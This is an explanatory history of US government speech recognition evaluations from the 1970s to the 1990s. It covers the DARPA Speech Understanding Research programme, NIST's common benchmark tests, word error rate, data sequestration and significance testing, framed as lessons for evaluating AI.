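# What Government-Run Speech Recognition Evaluations Teach About Testing AI

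## How speech recognisers are tested

Automatic speech recognition uses computers to turn recorded speech into text. From the 1980s on, the US government paid universities and companies to improve it, along with related technologies such as machine translation, and had a separate government laboratory test the resulting systems on recordings the developers had not seen. The testing went on for decades, often in yearly rounds. It influenced which methods researchers adopted or dropped, but some systems that scored well did badly in real use. Governments now test general-purpose AI models, and the speech programmes are an earlier example of a public body measuring technology that others build.

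Most of the money came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. According to DARPA's *ARPA is born*, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy created the agency as ARPA in February 1958. It was renamed DARPA in 1972, ARPA in 1993 and DARPA again in 1996, so either name can appear in papers on the same line of research.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory within the US Department of Commerce, ran the tests. It began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and changed its name in 1988. IEEE's *NIST* describes it as a non-regulatory agency, meaning it does not force its standards on industry.

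### Why some speech is harder than other speech

A speech recogniser converts a sound wave into a string of words. Its accuracy depends heavily on who is speaking, what they are saying and how they are recorded. Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) reports that a 1952 Bell Labs machine identified spoken digits with 97 to 99% accuracy, provided one particular person spoke them. The same textbook gives an error rate of about 25% for good systems from 2023 and 2024 when they transcribe four people talking over dinner, with the microphones some way off. The newer systems have a higher error rate because their task is much harder.

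A speech recogniser's score depends on the test conditions, and vendors have long taken advantage of this. In *Criteria in the design of experiments for speech recognition performance assessment*, Kingham (1989) complained that all manufacturers claimed 98% correct or better and that few described the conditions. Kingham wrote that results above 95% came from very small vocabularies of dissimilar words, ideal surroundings and consistent speakers.

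A recogniser's error rate depends heavily on speaking style. People who read aloud, or who know they are talking to a machine, slow down and speak more clearly. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, reports an experiment in which Mitch Weintraub had people hold spontaneous conversations and then read the transcripts aloud. Although the words were the same, the recogniser's error rate was 52.6% on the spontaneous speech and 28.8% on the read speech.

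The difficulty of a test also depends on who is speaking. A "speaker-dependent" system is trained on recordings of the person who will use it, while a "speaker-independent" one has to recognise people it was not trained on. This is easier when they talk like the people in the training recordings. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook gives error rates of 1.4% for clearly recorded audiobooks, 5.8% for telephone conversations between strangers and 16.2% for interviews with speakers of African American English. The last two figures come from different recordings in different settings, so dialect cannot account for the whole gap, but the textbook lists regional and ethnic dialects and children's speech as making recognition harder.

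Vocabulary size is only a rough guide to how hard a recognition task is, because the difficulty depends on how many words could plausibly come next. Researchers call the average number of such candidates the perplexity. Lippmann gives figures that show its effect for Resource Management, a collection of read-aloud queries to a naval database with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. With a grammar that listed which words could follow which, the perplexity was about 60 and the best recogniser got 3.6% of words wrong. Without the grammar, any of the 1,000 words could come next, and the best error rate was 17%.

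A poor microphone can greatly increase a recogniser's errors. In a 1995 test on sentences from business news, the leading system's error rate was 6.6% with a good microphone close to the mouth and roughly 24% with a cheap one, even though it had software to adjust for the difference. The error rate for a panel of human listeners rose from about 0.4% to 0.8%. Telephone speech is also harder to recognise because the line carries only part of the voice's frequency range.

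Lippmann also warns about comparing such numbers. Recognisers that developers had tuned to one corpus (a prepared collection of recordings, usually with correct transcripts) did worse on others, and no single system scored best on every corpus. His own comparison used the best machine for each corpus, which, as he says, makes the machines look better.

### Word error rate

The standard measure is the word error rate, or WER. A person first writes down what the speaker actually said, which gives the reference transcript. A scoring program then lines up the recogniser's output with the reference and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. Each change puts right one of three kinds of error. In a substitution the recogniser wrote a different word from the one spoken, in a deletion it left a spoken word out, and in an insertion it added a word that nobody said.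 The rate is

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

Suppose a traveller says "show me flights from boston to denver" and the recogniser returns "show me a flight from boston denver".

| Spoken | show | me | – | flights | from | boston | to | denver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | show | me | a | flight | from | boston | – | denver |
| Error | | | insertion | substitution | | | deletion | |

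That makes three errors against seven spoken words, or 43%. Lining up the two strings first keeps the count at three. Both have seven words, but a program that compared them position by position would find four mismatches, because the extra "a" pushes the next few words out of place.

The program could also have paired "flights" with "a" and counted "flight" as the extra word, and the total would still be three. Pallett says in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, his account of the June 1988 DARPA tests, that the scoring programs of the bureau and of BBN, one of the contractors, broke such ties differently but always gave the same score.

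A word error rate can exceed 100%, which surprises people who read it as the percentage of words the system got wrong. Extra words count as errors, but the denominator includes only the words that were spoken. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) describes a system that turned "summer's" into "some of us". The usual method counts this as one substitution and two insertions, which would give an error rate of 300% if "summer's" were the whole recording. The study counts this as a single error instead. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) points out that, over a longer recording, the rate passes 100% once insertions outnumber the words the system got right.

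WER also gives every word equal weight. The three errors in the flight example are harmless because any travel agent would still know what the customer wanted. If the recogniser's only error had been to return "dallas" for "denver", the rate would have been one in seven, or 14%, but the customer would have been looking at flights to the wrong city. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that a system that writes "Patricia" instead of "Patrick" gets the same mark as one that writes "playing".

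The people who ran the early tests knew that some errors matter less than others. Pallett reports that dropped instances of "the" made up a large share of the best systems' errors, and that most of them did not change the meaning. The bureau's software could count them separately, but laboratories could report that count only as a supplement to the official score. Jurafsky and Martin say researchers generally agree that it would be good to give "Tuesday" more weight than "of", but have not agreed on weights that work for every application. Counting all errors equally at least means that testers do not have to judge what each speaker meant.

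The tester must still decide what counts as a word. In March 1987 one laboratory's system output "San Diego" as two words where the official word list had one. Another's output "CITRUS-1", its internal label for one of the pronunciations of "citrus". Writing "is not" for "isn't" counted as two errors. Confusing words that sound alike, such as "to" and "two", also counted as an error in the 1987 tests. In June 1988 the bureau stopped counting these confusions as errors when a recogniser ran without a grammar, because sound alone could not distinguish the words. Pallett expected the change to improve scores slightly, so some of the apparent progress between 1987 and 1988 would have come from the new scoring rule.

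The bureau wrote a common scoring program from pieces that several laboratories contributed, and required everyone to use it. According to Jurafsky and Martin, NIST's later version, the free program sclite, is still the standard tool. For languages such as Mandarin, which people write without spaces between words, testers usually count errors by character rather than by word.

The scoring method understates the errors of very bad recognisers. Because the program looks for the smallest number of changes, it matches some words that agree only by chance. Melvyn Hunt, a researcher in Ottawa, measured the effect by simulation, and Pallett reports the results. The effect was negligible for a recogniser as good as the best of 1987. For a very poor one, with 19% of words right, the program found an insertion rate of 73% when the true rate was 100%, and almost no deletions when the true rate was 27%.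 These figures give a measured WER of about 154%, compared with a true WER of about 181%.

If one system scores 10.1% and another 10.4% on the same recordings, the difference may be due to chance. The usual check is to cut the recordings into short segments, take the difference between the two systems' error counts in each segment, and test whether the average difference is too far from zero to be chance. This check matters most when laboratories improve their systems by making many small changes and keeping each one that lowers the score (hill-climbing).

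### Training, development and test data

The kind of recogniser that DARPA's programmes came to favour learns from examples. Developers give the program many hours of speech with correct transcripts, called the training data, and it adjusts its internal numbers to fit them. They keep a smaller set of recordings, called the development data, out of training and score the system on it repeatedly while deciding what to change. The test data, also called evaluation data, is for the final score.

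A recogniser's score on its training data is a poor measure of how well it will handle new speech. A program that stored each training recording next to its transcript would make no errors on those recordings and be useless on any others. Real recognisers do not go that far, but they do adapt to the voices, phrases and microphones they were trained on, so tests that reuse these overstate their accuracy. Testing on new sentences does not prevent this if the speakers also appear in the training data. One recogniser of spoken letters in Lippmann's survey was trained on 120 people and tested on 30 others, so its 5% error rate measures how well it handles unfamiliar voices.

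Before the June 1988 tests, DARPA researchers noticed that eight of the twelve test speakers also appeared in a pool of recordings that laboratories might use to train speaker-independent systems. The researchers met that May and agreed on a standard training set of 72 speakers that excluded the test speakers.

Development data also becomes less reliable for measuring performance, but more slowly. The program isn't trained on it directly, but each time developers keep a change because the development score fell, they fit the system a little more closely to those recordings. After a few hundred such choices, the development score also overstates how well the system would do on new recordings. The same would happen to test data if developers could score themselves on it whenever they liked, so the tester has to hold some material back, known as sequestered or blind data. In 1988 the bureau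 did not use the recordings it had set aside for formal evaluation and drew the test from other unused material. It released some of the reserved recordings for the two rounds of 1989 and kept the rest for later.

*Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST* (Hogan, Carnahan and colleagues, 2001) describes how a typical round worked. NIST prepared development and test sets together with the research groups. The developers ran their own systems on the test recordings and sent back the output. NIST then scored all the output in the same way, checked which differences were statistically significant and tabulated the results. NIST did not need a copy of anyone's software, but the developers had the test recordings from then on. Each set could therefore serve as a blind test only once, and every new round needed new recordings and transcripts.

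The linguist Mark Liberman calls the whole arrangement, with its shared training data, fixed metric and open competition, the "common task" method, Liberman, in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*. NIST applied it well beyond transcription. NIST's *Benchmark Tests* (2007), a web page last updated in March 2008, lists fourteen series of tests begun since 1996, and LDC's *NIST Evaluations* adds several later ones. (LDC is the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplied much of the data.) Eight programmes, in order of their starting dates, show the range:

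| Years | Task | Metric | Sponsor | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1976 | Understanding spoken sentences with a 1,000-word vocabulary (Speech Understanding Research) | Share of sentences misunderstood | ARPA | No neutral tester |
| 1987–1995 | Transcribing sentences read aloud: naval database queries, later business news | WER | DARPA | NIST |
| 1990–1994 | Answering spoken questions about air travel (ATIS) | Wrong and missing answers | DARPA | NIST |
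| 1992–2017 | Transcribing telephone conversations (Switchboard) | WER | DARPA | NIST; later the developers themselves |
| 1996 onwards | Deciding whether a particular person is speaking | Misses and false alarms, weighted by cost | US government agencies | NIST |
| 2001–2011 | Machine translation, chiefly from Arabic and Chinese (TIDES and GALE) | Overlap with human translations; later, the amount of correction needed | DARPA | NIST |
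| 2013–2016 | Finding spoken keywords in a language revealed shortly before the test (OpenKWS) | Missed and false detections combined | IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder | NIST |
| 2016 onwards | Extracting information from languages with little data, at short notice (LoReHLT) | Varies by task | DARPA | NIST |

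## The Speech Understanding Research programme, 1971–1976

DARPA began its first large speech programme soon after two public attacks on computer processing of language, both led by John Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Labs. In 1966 he chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reviewed American work on machine translation. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) summarises the committee's findings. The committee held that the country had enough human translators to meet demand. It found that readers took longer over machine translations than human ones and understood less, even after an editor had corrected the text, and that the editing made machine translation more expensive than human translation. The committee wanted the government to support linguistics as a science but did not expect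 this to improve machine translation. American research on machine translation then almost stopped for more than a decade.

In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, "Whither Speech Recognition?", Pierce argued that people catch only part of what someone says and guess the rest from what they know of the language and the subject. His example, repeated by Furui (2015), was a noisy train, where native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine would need a native speaker's intelligence and command of the language to transcribe ordinary speech.

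He also complained about how researchers worked. Kube-Dojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history, quotes his remark that most of them behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". A researcher would take up an idea, build a recogniser around it and report how often it worked. Pierce accepted that such machines reached about 95% on small vocabularies with few speakers. But such a score does not show which part of the design produced it, or whether another design would have done as well, so it gives the next researcher little to build on. As Furui summarises it, Pierce charged that researchers had spent the money and gained experience, but had done no experiments and gained no sure knowledge. This complaint at least suggested a remedy, and Charles Wayne, the DARPA manager who restarted speech funding in the 1980s, answered it with shared tests.

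Bell Labs stopped its own speech recognition research for several years. Cieri and colleagues say the letter damaged funding for speech technology more generally. Two years after the letter, DARPA still committed $15 million to Speech Understanding Research, according to IEEE's *Speech Recognition* (2021), a set of lecture slides.

### The 1971 target

DARPA originally wanted a much more capable system than it got. Bill Woods of the contractor BBN described the original request at a workshop in November 1975, recorded in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975). The agency asked a panel of experts whether someone could build a system in three years that handled 10,000 words, any number of speakers and noisy input, and kept up with the speaker. After a couple of days the panel said no, but thought there was a good chance of success with five years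 and easier conditions.

Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University chaired the panel, which published its goals in May 1971. Kube-Dojo reproduces them. By 1976 a system should accept continuous speech from many cooperative speakers of General American English, in a quiet room and over a good microphone. It could have a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a "highly artificial syntax" and a narrow task such as looking things up in a database. Developers could tune it slightly to each speaker. Its semantic error had to be below 10%, and it had to run in "a few times real time". The panel gave these goals a moderate chance of success.

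Semantic error is the share of sentences the system misunderstands. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, explains how one team counted it. Their program turned each spoken sentence into a database query. A sentence counted as understood if its query was identical to the one a perfect transcript would have produced, even if the program got some of the words wrong. In the team's final test, the program got at least one word wrong in 19% of sentences but misunderstood only 9%.

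Unlike word error rate, this measure doesn't penalise a dropped "the" if the query comes out the same. But the score depends on the application. A recogniser can get many words wrong and still produce the right query if the database accepts only a few kinds, but fewer if the database makes finer distinctions. Two teams with different databases can therefore report the same semantic error even if their recognisers differ considerably in quality. DARPA returned to the problem of scoring understanding in 1990, using questions about air travel.

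The panel also saw that a threshold alone would not be enough. Its report called for public data of known structure, because without it nobody could understand different teams' claims or the basis for them. This came close to answering Pierce. But the programme had no neutral tester to prepare such data, and the panel was not independent of the contractors. Newell and Raj Reddy came from Carnegie Mellon and Woods from BBN, and both organisations went on to build systems.

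### Harpy and its rivals

Four systems had results at the end of the programme in September 1976. Carnegie Mellon built two of them, Harpy and Hearsay-II. BBN built HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean", and the System Development Corporation (SDC) built the fourth. A system from the Stanford Research Institute ran only with a simulated recogniser. Wayne Lea, a speech scientist, later compared the results with the 1971 goals, and Erman and colleagues reprint his comparison. The branching factor in the table is the average number of words the grammar allows next, a measure loosely related to perplexity.

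| | Harpy | Hearsay-II | HWIM | SDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Document retrieval | Document retrieval | Travel planning | Data retrieval |
| Vocabulary | 1,011 | 1,011 | 1,097 | 1,000 |
| Branching factor | 33 | 33 or 46 | 196 | 105 |
| Speakers | 3 men, 2 women | 1 man | 3 men | 1 man |
| Tuning sentences per speaker | 20 | 20 | None | None |
| Test sentences | 184 | 22 | 124 | 54 |
| Semantic error | 5% | 9% or 26% | 56% | 76% |
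| Million instructions per second of speech (goal: about 300) | 28 | 85 | 500 | 92 |

Harpy met the target, and its margin was probably too large to be luck. Its 5% error rate on 184 sentences means it misunderstood about nine. If its true error rate had been 10%, we would expect about 18 errors, and nine or fewer would occur in only one or two of every hundred such tests. Hearsay-II's 9% is much weaker evidence because it misunderstood two sentences out of only 22, and a third error would have raised its rate to 14%. Hearsay-II clearly missed the target with the looser of its two grammars.

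Harpy owed much of its success to the way it used its grammar. Before anyone spoke to it, a program worked out every sentence the grammar allowed and stored each one as a path through one large network. Erman and colleagues illustrate this with a toy grammar. Each sentence begins with "please", followed by "help" or "show" and then "me" or "us". Sentences with "show" then end with "everything" or "something".

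The toy grammar has seven words and allows six sentences. With it, a recogniser never has to choose between more than two words at a time, and those words sound quite different. Without it, any of the seven words could come next, giving 2,401 possible four-word strings. The grammar allows only four of them. Even if the last word is unclear, the recogniser only has to choose between "everything" and "something".

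For the real task, the program replaced each word in the network with its possible pronunciations and adjusted them for the way neighbouring words run together. The resulting network had 15,000 points and took 13 hours to compute. To recognise a sentence, Harpy worked through the sound from start to finish and scored each short segment against the points that could come next. It dropped any path that fell too far behind the best one, a method called beam search. It usually checked only about 3% of the network, yet kept enough alternatives to recover from a stretch of sound it had matched poorly.

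The method also limits what a user can say. Harpy looked for the allowed sentence that best matched the sound, so it could not return a sentence outside the grammar. With the toy grammar, a person who asked "please tell us everything" would have got "please show us everything" or some other allowed sentence, if the system returned anything. The 5% error rate therefore applies to speakers who kept to the permitted sentences.

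Hearsay-II's developers measured how much the grammar affected errors. On 34 test sentences, the system misunderstood 11.8% with the full 1,011-word vocabulary and a restrictive grammar. With only 250 words but a less restrictive grammar, it misunderstood 20.6%. The difference is just three sentences, but it is consistent with Lippmann's figures for the naval database queries.

The 1971 target let each team choose its own grammar, so the scores in the table are almost impossible to compare. HWIM had to choose among about six times as many words as Harpy at each step, and it had no tuning sentences from its speakers. It answered questions about a research group's travel, such as the round-trip fare to Chicago. Harpy might have beaten HWIM on that task too, but nobody tried it. Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, say that most systems had different tasks, speakers and recording conditions,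 and that researchers had no agreed way to correct for the differences. Kube-Dojo, however, describes the contractors as competing on one common task.

Harpy and Hearsay-II are the exception, since Carnegie Mellon tested them on the same task and data. Harpy was both faster and more accurate, and Hearsay-II's developers thought there were three reasons. Harpy searched more of the possible sentences before giving up on any. It had better rules for how words run together, which Hearsay-II could also have used. And its developers had tuned it far more thoroughly, partly because each test run took little computer time and partly because they had settled its structure earlier. Hearsay-II's final set of components dated only from August 1976. So even the fairest comparison in the programme reflected how much each system had been tuned as well as how good its design was.

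Because the teams reported their own results, the figures also vary between accounts. Reddy's 1977 paper, *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, gives Hearsay-II a semantic error of 16% with the simpler grammar, while Lea's table gives 9%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Reddy's came from about 100 sentences in the training data, while the team describes its later 9% result as a blind test on 23 new sentences.

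### A success with no successor

Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon work, called the programme one of the few cases in artificial intelligence where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. He was right on the terms agreed in 1971. Erman and colleagues, including Reddy, wrote a little more cautiously that Harpy was the only system that clearly met the specifications.

Harpy met the speed target because the panel had set it for a much faster computer than Carnegie Mellon's. The target was "a few times real time" on a machine that executed 100 million instructions a second, or roughly 300 million instructions for each second of speech. Harpy needed 28 million, about a tenth of that. But Carnegie Mellon's machine executed only about 0.35 million instructions a second, so Harpy took 80 times as long as the speech itself, as IEEE notes. A user would have waited four minutes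 for the answer to a three-second question. Each sentence cost about five dollars to process.

Harpy also depended on favourable conditions. Reddy reports a word error rate of 2% in a separate test on strings of spoken digits, a far easier task. The rate rose to 7% when the system used the same sound patterns for 20 different speakers, and to as much as 11% over the telephone. Larger vocabularies and freer grammars would have made the network grow very quickly, and Hearsay-II's developers doubted that Harpy's design could absorb the more complex knowledge such tasks would need. All of this is consistent with Pierce's earlier view that recognisers could work for narrow purposes but general ones were far away.

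The programme did better on his complaint about knowledge than the final scores suggest, since a pass mark for semantic error doesn't measure what researchers learn. Carnegie Mellon built a series of systems and learned from each. Its first, Hearsay-I, got 69% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks. Dragon, which James Baker built on a statistical model of sound sequences, cut this to 51% but ran five to ten times slower. Harpy kept Dragon's idea of putting all the knowledge into a single network and added the faster search. Hearsay-II's separate programs for sounds, words and phrases posted their guesses in a shared store, the "blackboard", and researchers copied this arrangement for image analysis and protein crystallography.

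Researchers also could not tell from the final scores why one system worked and another did not. Reddy counted 10 to 15 design decisions in a speech system, each with 3 to 10 reasonable options, and estimated that between one million and 100 million systems were possible. He added that the choices interact, so researchers can judge each one only within a complete system. Four systems with one final score each cover very little of that range. Finding out which choices mattered would have taken many more tests, on shared data.

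Good results did not bring more money, and funding had begun to tighten before there were any results. At the November 1975 workshop, ten months before the final tests, Major David Carlstrom of DARPA said that funding was reaching "a very strained point". The programme was due to end in a year, and he said the agency would probably find it hard to keep paying as much. By then DARPA's new director, George Heilmeier, was pressing for research with direct military uses, and critics faulted the speech work because it was not tied to any project that the armed services would take over. Neither he nor the critics were likely to be persuaded by a system that took 80 seconds to process each second of speech.

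Accounts differ on how bad the following years were. Cieri and colleagues describe a ten-year break in DARPA's funding, part of a long "hibernation" for language technology that ended around 1986. IEEE dates the next DARPA speech task to 1985. But in a talk published in NASA's *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (1977), Commander Mike Curran of the US Navy said that government and industry were spending more on speech despite the programme's end. More than a dozen agencies were supporting such work. Curran also saw the money moving from basic research to engineering, and companies were designing recognisers for very specific markets. Both accounts can be true, since others were paying for modest products after DARPA stopped funding ambitious research.

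With an agreed threshold, DARPA could tell on a fixed date whether a system had succeeded, and the contractors could not choose a flattering definition of success afterwards. This was an improvement on the demonstrations Pierce had mocked. But DARPA had no next target once a system reached the threshold, and because each team chose its own grammar, a team could come closer to passing by restricting what users could say. When DARPA returned to speech in the 1980s, it gave every contractor the same sentences to recognise.

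## Read speech, 1987–1995: the first common tests

The idea of giving everyone the same test was older than DARPA's speech programmes. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026), Freiesleben and Zezulka find many of the idea's principles in Bill Highleyman's 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters. Highleyman also mailed his data to other researchers.

In an early comparison of speech recognisers, Doddington and Schalk (1981), of Texas Instruments, tested the products then on the market, when buyers otherwise had little to go on but manufacturers' claims. Texas Instruments' recordings of 20 words and the spoken alphabet later became a benchmark for DARPA's researchers. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards worked out the test procedure in a 1985 paper, which described the factors that affect a recogniser's performance and how to measure that performance. A year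 later he used the paper as the model for DARPA's tests.

Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits Charles Wayne of DARPA with restoring the funding that Pierce's criticism had driven away. Wayne made evaluation the centre of the research and favoured evaluations whose results would please sponsors. Church says Wayne restarted the funding in the mid-1980s, but others say he joined DARPA in 1988, when the tests were already under way. If the later date is right, he took over and expanded tests that others had started.

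Frederick Jelinek, who led speech research at IBM, also gets some of the credit. In 1987 he told Jacob Schwartz of DARPA that language research needed far larger collections of data. Schwartz passed this on to Wayne, who called the meeting that led to the Linguistic Data Consortium.

### One round of testing

The first common test, in March 1987, used Resource Management, the read-aloud queries to a naval database. Agreeing on the task took more than a year. Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, dates the first draft of the issues to December 1985. He discussed it the next summer on visits to Carnegie Mellon, BBN, MIT, Texas Instruments and Dragon Systems, then circulated an outline for DARPA's researchers to debate that autumn. The original plan was to use 1,200 test sentences for each type of system. In January 1987 the laboratories, the bureau and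 DARPA cut this to 100, partly because the recognisers were slow.

The written plan settled details that a laboratory could otherwise have turned to its advantage. It specified the microphone. Each laboratory had to run its system once with a grammar and once without, changing nothing else between runs. The percentages had to cover every sentence in the test, including any that the system had failed to process. The plan also set spelling rules, which counted "Hong Kong" as one word and "Bering Strait" as two.

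The laboratories used the same training data. BBN had written the sentences and Texas Instruments had recorded people reading them. About half of the recordings were for training and the rest were for two rounds of tests. In March 1987 the laboratories still used their own scoring programs, but by October the bureau had distributed a standard one, so a laboratory could score itself the same way the bureau would.

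The test recordings reached Carnegie Mellon and BBN in the last week of February. The laboratories ran the test on their own computers, so the bureau had to trust them not to tune their systems on the recordings first. The rules prohibited this but allowed laboratories to rerun the recordings to show the effect of a different grammar or design. Pallett recognised that this repeated use amounted to training on the test and made the recordings less useful afterwards.

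The bureau also sent three people to read 30 sentences each to the recognisers in person. Two of them had to wait for each answer before reading the next sentence. In half an hour the systems got through only three to five sentences, and the visitors read in the rest for processing later. By October the systems typically answered within 30 seconds. According to Pallett, error rates for the visitors were similar to those for the recorded speakers, but higher than for some of the practised speakers laboratories used in their own demonstrations. This suggests that a demonstration could make a system look more accurate than it would be with other speakers. The bureau dropped the visits in 1988 because they took so much work.

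Deadlines became tight once the routine was established. For a trial round in 1992, NIST sent out the test recordings on 17 January, collected results on 17 February and returned scores two days later, in time for a workshop the following week. In 1991 it printed "LATE" beside any result that missed the deadline.

Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1994), in *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, describe the first official adjudication period for the transcription tests, when laboratories could dispute the reference transcripts. Six laboratories challenged the transcripts of 151 sentences, and NIST revised 83 of them, so the laboratories were catching real faults. Most of the revisions allowed a second spelling or resolved an ambiguous word, and the rest corrected plain mistakes.

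The round ended with a workshop where teams explained how they had obtained their scores, so a method that had worked for one laboratory became available to all. *Session 2* (Pallett, 1991) summarises the fourteen papers at the February 1991 workshop, three of them from groups without DARPA funding. SRI International credited its recent gains to "tied mixtures", a technique that builds the model of every sound from one shared stock of patterns. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was using the same technique.

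### Results on Resource Management

Most of the leading systems used hidden Markov models (HMMs), which developed the statistical approach James Baker had tried in Dragon. An HMM treats a word as a series of states that a listener can't observe directly. Each state has a probability of producing each sound and a probability of moving to the next state, and the program estimates these probabilities from the training data. To recognise a sentence, the program looks for the string of words most likely to have produced the sound.

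In October 1987, the best systems using a grammar got about 96% of words right, and their word error rate was roughly 6.5% once insertions (words the speaker hadn't said) are counted. Pallett treated 20% of words right as a typical result without a grammar, though it was also something of a worst case. That result included so many insertions that the word error rate was about 155%. By February 1991, the best system, which Lincoln Laboratory had trained on the test speakers' own voices, had a word error rate of 1.8% with a grammar and 8.7% without one.

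The table gives a selection of the February 1991 results for unfamiliar speakers. Each system had the same 300 sentences to transcribe.

| System | WER with grammar | Sentences with any error, with grammar | WER without grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 3.6% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| BBN, trained on 109 speakers | 3.8% | 21.0% | 18.8% |
| BBN, trained on 12 speakers | 3.8% | 23.0% | – |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | 4.4% | 23.3% | 19.7% |
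| SRI | 4.8% | 26.0% | 17.6% |
| AT&T | 5.2% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| MIT Laboratory for Computer Science | 8.0% | 33.7% | – |
| Boston University, segment model | 9.7% | 47.3% | – |

Unlike the scores from 1976, these are easy to compare. The two systems that modelled whole segments of sound came last, with far more errors than the HMM systems. Boston University also combined its segment model with a BBN recogniser. The combination got 5.6% of words wrong, against 5.4% for the BBN recogniser alone, so adding the segment model did not reduce word errors. BBN entered one system trained on 12 speakers and another trained on 109, and they performed about equally well. The 12 were probably the speakers who had each read 600 training sentences, which would have made up for the lack of variety.

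Progress between 1987 and 1991 is harder to measure because the early test sets had flaws. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions under which a test score is a sound estimate of how a system will do on new material of the same kind. The test set must be independent of the system, drawn at random from that material, and large enough.

The 1987 tests fell short on all three. BBN had written every sentence in the corpus and both laboratories had the full list, so some of their grammars fitted the exact test sentences, even though the recordings were new. The sample was not random either. In March the bureau mostly took the first 25 sentences on each known speaker's tape, and people tend to read more carefully at the start of a session. In October it reused ten sentences per speaker that BBN's system had got wrong in March, to show progress on difficult material, but nobody completed the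 analysis. The June 1988 sentences may have come from later in the sessions, when people read more casually, and Pallett took the blame for this.

The March test was also small, with only 100 sentences. The sentences for unfamiliar speakers contained 836 words, so a system with a 6.5% error rate would have made about 54 errors. The bureau increased the number of sentences to 300 in 1988.

### Deciding whether two systems differ

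NIST's matched-pairs test works on the differences between two systems' error counts, segment by segment. Suppose that the segments are whole sentences and that there are 300 of them. A sentence that someone mumbled is hard for both systems, so taking the difference removes much of the variation that has nothing to do with which one is better. If the average difference is 0.10 errors per sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.8, then

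standard error = 0.8 ÷ √300 = 0.046

z = 0.10 ÷ 0.046 = 2.2

If the systems were equally good, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 in only 5% of tests, and it would reach 2.2 in either direction in about 3%. This difference is therefore significant at the usual 5% level.

Resource Management sentences averaged about 8.4 words, so 0.10 errors per sentence is a gap of 1.2 percentage points in word error rate. On 100 sentences, the standard error would have been 0.08 and z only 1.25, so the March 1987 test could easily have missed a gap of that size.

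In 1991 NIST used a different check, the McNemar test, which compares two systems only on whether they got each sentence entirely right. It ignores sentences that both got right or both got wrong. If one system alone failed on *b* sentences and the other alone failed on *c*, then z is roughly (*b* − *c*) ÷ √(*b* + *c*). A difference of 12 sentences is significant if the systems disagreed on 30, split 21 to 9 (z is about 2.2), but not if they disagreed on 60, split 36 to 24 (z is about 1.5).

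By this test, Carnegie Mellon's system was significantly better than all the others for unfamiliar speakers except BBN's two. Carnegie Mellon's system made a mistake in 58 of the 300 sentences, the BBN system trained on 12 speakers in 69, and Lincoln Laboratory's in 70. Carnegie Mellon's lead over Lincoln Laboratory was significant and its lead over this BBN system was not, but the two leads differed by only one sentence, so it would be wrong to conclude that BBN had matched Carnegie Mellon and Lincoln Laboratory had not.

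Comparing every pair of systems in a large table can also produce false positives. Eleven systems make 55 pairs, so at the 5% level we would expect two or three "significant" differences even if all eleven were equally good.

### The Wall Street Journal tests

By 1991 researchers disagreed about how much more they could learn from Resource Management. Hy Murveit of SRI thought its 3,990 sentences for training systems to recognize unfamiliar speakers were holding back progress. Richard Schwartz of BBN objected that error rates were still falling steadily. DARPA replaced the corpus with a larger one based on the *Wall Street Journal*. The new corpus had test sets for vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words.

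The new task was much harder. Pallett (1992), in *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results*, reports a trial round with four laboratories. For unfamiliar speakers, the lowest error rate was 16.6% with the smaller vocabulary and 32.8% with the larger, 20,000-word one. In both cases the speakers read punctuation marks aloud, which made the task easier. Without spoken punctuation, the lowest error rate with the larger vocabulary was 37.9%. Between 2.0 and 2.5% of the words in that test were not in the vocabulary, so the recognisers could not output them.

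More training on the speaker's own voice greatly reduced errors. With the smaller vocabulary and spoken punctuation, the best error rate was 12.9% for people who had recorded 600 training sentences and 6.7% for those who had recorded about 2,400. The laboratories had had little time to build their systems. Several participants suggested that NIST could cite the best scores without naming the systems, and NIST published only those scores.

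In November 1993 NIST used a new test design, the "hub and spoke", developed by a committee of twelve people from twelve organisations. *The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation* (Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues, 1994) lists the committee's members; CSR stands for continuous speech recognition. Half of those organisations entered systems in that year's transcription tests, so the test-takers had a large part in writing the test.

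Every laboratory had to enter at least one of two hubs, which used clear read speech and a good microphone. Hub 1 had an effective vocabulary of 64,000 words and Hub 2 one of 5,000. Each laboratory had to submit a baseline result using standard training data and a standard language model. For Hub 1 the language model was a trigram, which estimates how likely each word is from the two before it. The laboratory could then submit a second result using training data and a language model of its choice. The baseline results allowed a fair comparison of recognisers, and the gap between a laboratory's two results roughly showed how much its own additions had helped. BBN's additions, for instance, cut its error rate by 13.9%.

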